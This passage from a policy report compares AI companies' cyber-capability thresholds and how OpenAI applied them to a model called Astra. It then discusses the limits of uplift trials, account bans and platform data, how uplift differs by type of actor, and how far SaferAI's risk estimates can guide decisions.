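| Company and threshold | What the model must do | Evidence that fits the wording best |
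|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets | Exercises with agents |
| OpenAI, Critical | Exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help, or devise and carry out new attacks from a general goal | Exercises and expert-led tests |
| Amazon, Critical | Give "material uplift" that lets a moderately skilled actor find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation | Trials with people |
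| Microsoft, High | Give "meaningful uplift" to a low- to medium-skilled actor's highly disruptive attacks | Trials with people |
| Google, Cyber uplift level 1 | Give enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | A full threat model |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | Automate the compromise of a well-protected corporate network quickly, or far below black-market prices | Exercises and cost estimates |
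| Magic, Critical | Among other conditions, cut an expert's cost of finding unknown flaws at least tenfold | Cost estimates |

Companies revise these documents often. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* referred to enhancing or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks. Anthropic replaced it in February 2026 with version 3.0, which GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes as a substantial update. The company has issued four more versions since. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, sets out procedures for risk reports and external review.

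OpenAI specifies its evidence in unusual detail. Under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), every covered model goes through automated tests. An internal safety group can then ask for "deep dives", such as attacks by human experts or studies by outside evaluators, and judges all the evidence together. OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, which addresses legal requirements in California and the European Union, is still based on the older one. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but it still applied the existing cyber thresholds to Astra in September.

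These decisions can happen quickly, as they did with Astra. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company couldn't rule out the Critical level. By September 1, OpenAI had concluded from benchmarks and expert-led tests that Astra had reached that level. Two days later, OpenAI released the model with stronger safeguards, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

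OpenAI didn't need a trial with people, because its Critical threshold concerns what a model can do without them. A company whose threshold depends on uplift for a moderately skilled person would have more reason to run one, but RAND published its trial about four months after the last session, which is far too slow for a decision that takes 25 days. The company would have to infer the uplift from tests of agents working without the person.

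Whether uplift is "material" also depends on what the model is compared with. Amazon counts only uplift beyond what other publicly available research or tools provide. Suppose moderately skilled people succeed at a task 5% of the time without AI, 35% with the best downloadable model and 45% with a new one. The new model's uplift is 40 percentage points compared with no AI, but only 10 compared with public tools. By the earlier formula, a trial would need about 18 people per group to detect the 40-point uplift and about 375 to detect the 10-point uplift.

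Comparing each new model with the tools already public can make every release look minor even when the total change is large. If five companies, one after another, publicly release models that each raise the success rate by eight points, none may count as material, although together they add 40 points. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons avoids this problem by comparing a novice who has the model with one who has the tools of 2021. But a fixed baseline could show a large uplift for a model that adds nothing to what people can already get.

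Few companies state how much uplift or harm is too much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company got less than 25% for defining the risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. SaferAI's own researchers proposed the standard behind these scores, so other reviewers might have been more generous. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, but a violation is hard to prove when the framework sets no measurable threshold.

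### What bans and platform data miss

In SaferAI's models, attackers have unrestricted access to AI. Murray and colleagues suggest that a later version could multiply the risk by the chance that an attacker gets that access. Refusals and account bans lower this chance, but much less once attackers can download a comparable model.

AISI estimates that a comparable downloadable model follows after four months, based on tests of single skills, or seven months, based on simulated networks. Through most of 2025, the delay was six to ten months. If the four-to-seven-month estimate applied to GPT-6 Astra, a comparable downloadable model would appear between January and April 2027, though AISI warns that the delay may not hold for the largest jumps in capability.

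A ban therefore sets an attacker back by roughly four to seven months of progress. If the time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, the attacker has to use a model that can handle tasks about 36% to 55% as long. That setback could stop an attack on a well-protected network but might not matter much to someone attacking neglected websites.

The same delay limits what platform data can show. Suppose an AI company catches and bans 30% of the people who misuse its models. In the first year, 900 of 1,000 misusers use its models, so it bans 270. In the second year, there are 2,000 misusers, but only 800 still use its models, so it bans 240. Bans fall by 11% even though the number of misusers doubles.

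People who remain on a hosted model may also differ from those who leave. Some stay because they need the newest abilities, and others because they don't know how to run a model themselves. A change in the average skill of banned users could therefore come from who has left.

Some misuse of downloadable models can still be detected, because many people rent the models from hosting services, which can keep records and close accounts. OpenAI wants governments to require these services, as well as AI developers, to secure the systems they control. But hosting services can't monitor or cut off private copies, and the attackers most likely to run one are those with the money, skill and patience for a long operation. Platform data may therefore become least informative about sustained operations.

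### Uplift for different kinds of actor

A single figure for uplift can also hide who benefits. In their September 2026 biosecurity review, Chan and colleagues recommend reporting uplift separately for different groups of users. Lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, but they still have to do physical work they may not be capable of. Organized groups can turn the same information into results more easily because they pool skills and equipment. Insiders can get around identity checks and monitoring, which makes safeguards on the AI model less useful against them. States gain proportionally less because they can already do so much, but a small improvement may matter more when they combine it with specialist staff and advanced laboratories.

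The invented figures below show what happens to an average. They give each kind of actor's chance of completing some difficult project.

| Actor | Number | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Added successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone actors | 900 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 5.0 | 3.6 |
| Groups | 70 | 2% | 6% | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Insiders | 20 | 10% | 15% | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| States | 10 | 40% | 50% | 1.25 | 1.0 |
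| All | 1,000 | 0.83% | 1.67% | 2.0 | 8.4 |

The overall ratio of 2.0 doesn't describe any of the four kinds of actor. Lone actors have the largest ratio and add the most successes, but each state's chance of success rises by ten percentage points, compared with 0.4 for each lone actor. If a state's success does a hundred times as much damage as a lone actor's, states account for most of the added harm. An official who wants to prevent amateur attacks would need a different row of the table from one who worries about hostile governments.

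Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. If so, a trial with novices could miss the people AI helps most.

SaferAI's nine models treat attackers at different levels separately, but none covers an insider. AI might help a disgruntled employee, who already has access, more than an equally unskilled outsider. Trials that give everyone the same starting point can't detect this difference.

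### Whether to act on the numbers

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions. They call the results illustrative and warn readers not to treat them as a forecast. Simulated experts supplied most of the estimates, and no data directly link benchmark scores to the number of real attacks. The models also don't account in detail for defenders who improve in response or for rare disasters that could make up much of the expected harm.

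A precise-looking number can make these problems worse. If plausible estimates differ by a factor of ten, a company can choose one that supports what it already wanted to do, and outsiders may not notice how much the result depends on that choice.

SaferAI replies that published numbers help experts find exactly where they disagree, which is difficult when everyone uses words such as "significant". Aviation and nuclear power took decades to refine their methods, and Murray and colleagues hope AI risk assessment can develop similarly. For now, they consider the models useful for comparing risks and setting priorities. A company that refuses to estimate its risk still has to choose a security budget, so it relies on an implicit estimate that nobody has checked.

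Even comparisons need care, as the odd result for espionage shows. It is safer to check whether a decision changes anywhere within the plausible range of estimates. For example, a security measure that costs $2 million a year and prevents 20% of losses is worth buying if expected annual losses exceed $10 million. If estimates run from $12 million to $120 million, the company can buy it without knowing which estimate is right, but if they run from $3 million to $30 million, it needs to find out which term causes the disagreement. Among SaferAI's human experts, that would often be the number of actors or attempts, and another test of an agent on a simulated network would do little to narrow the range.
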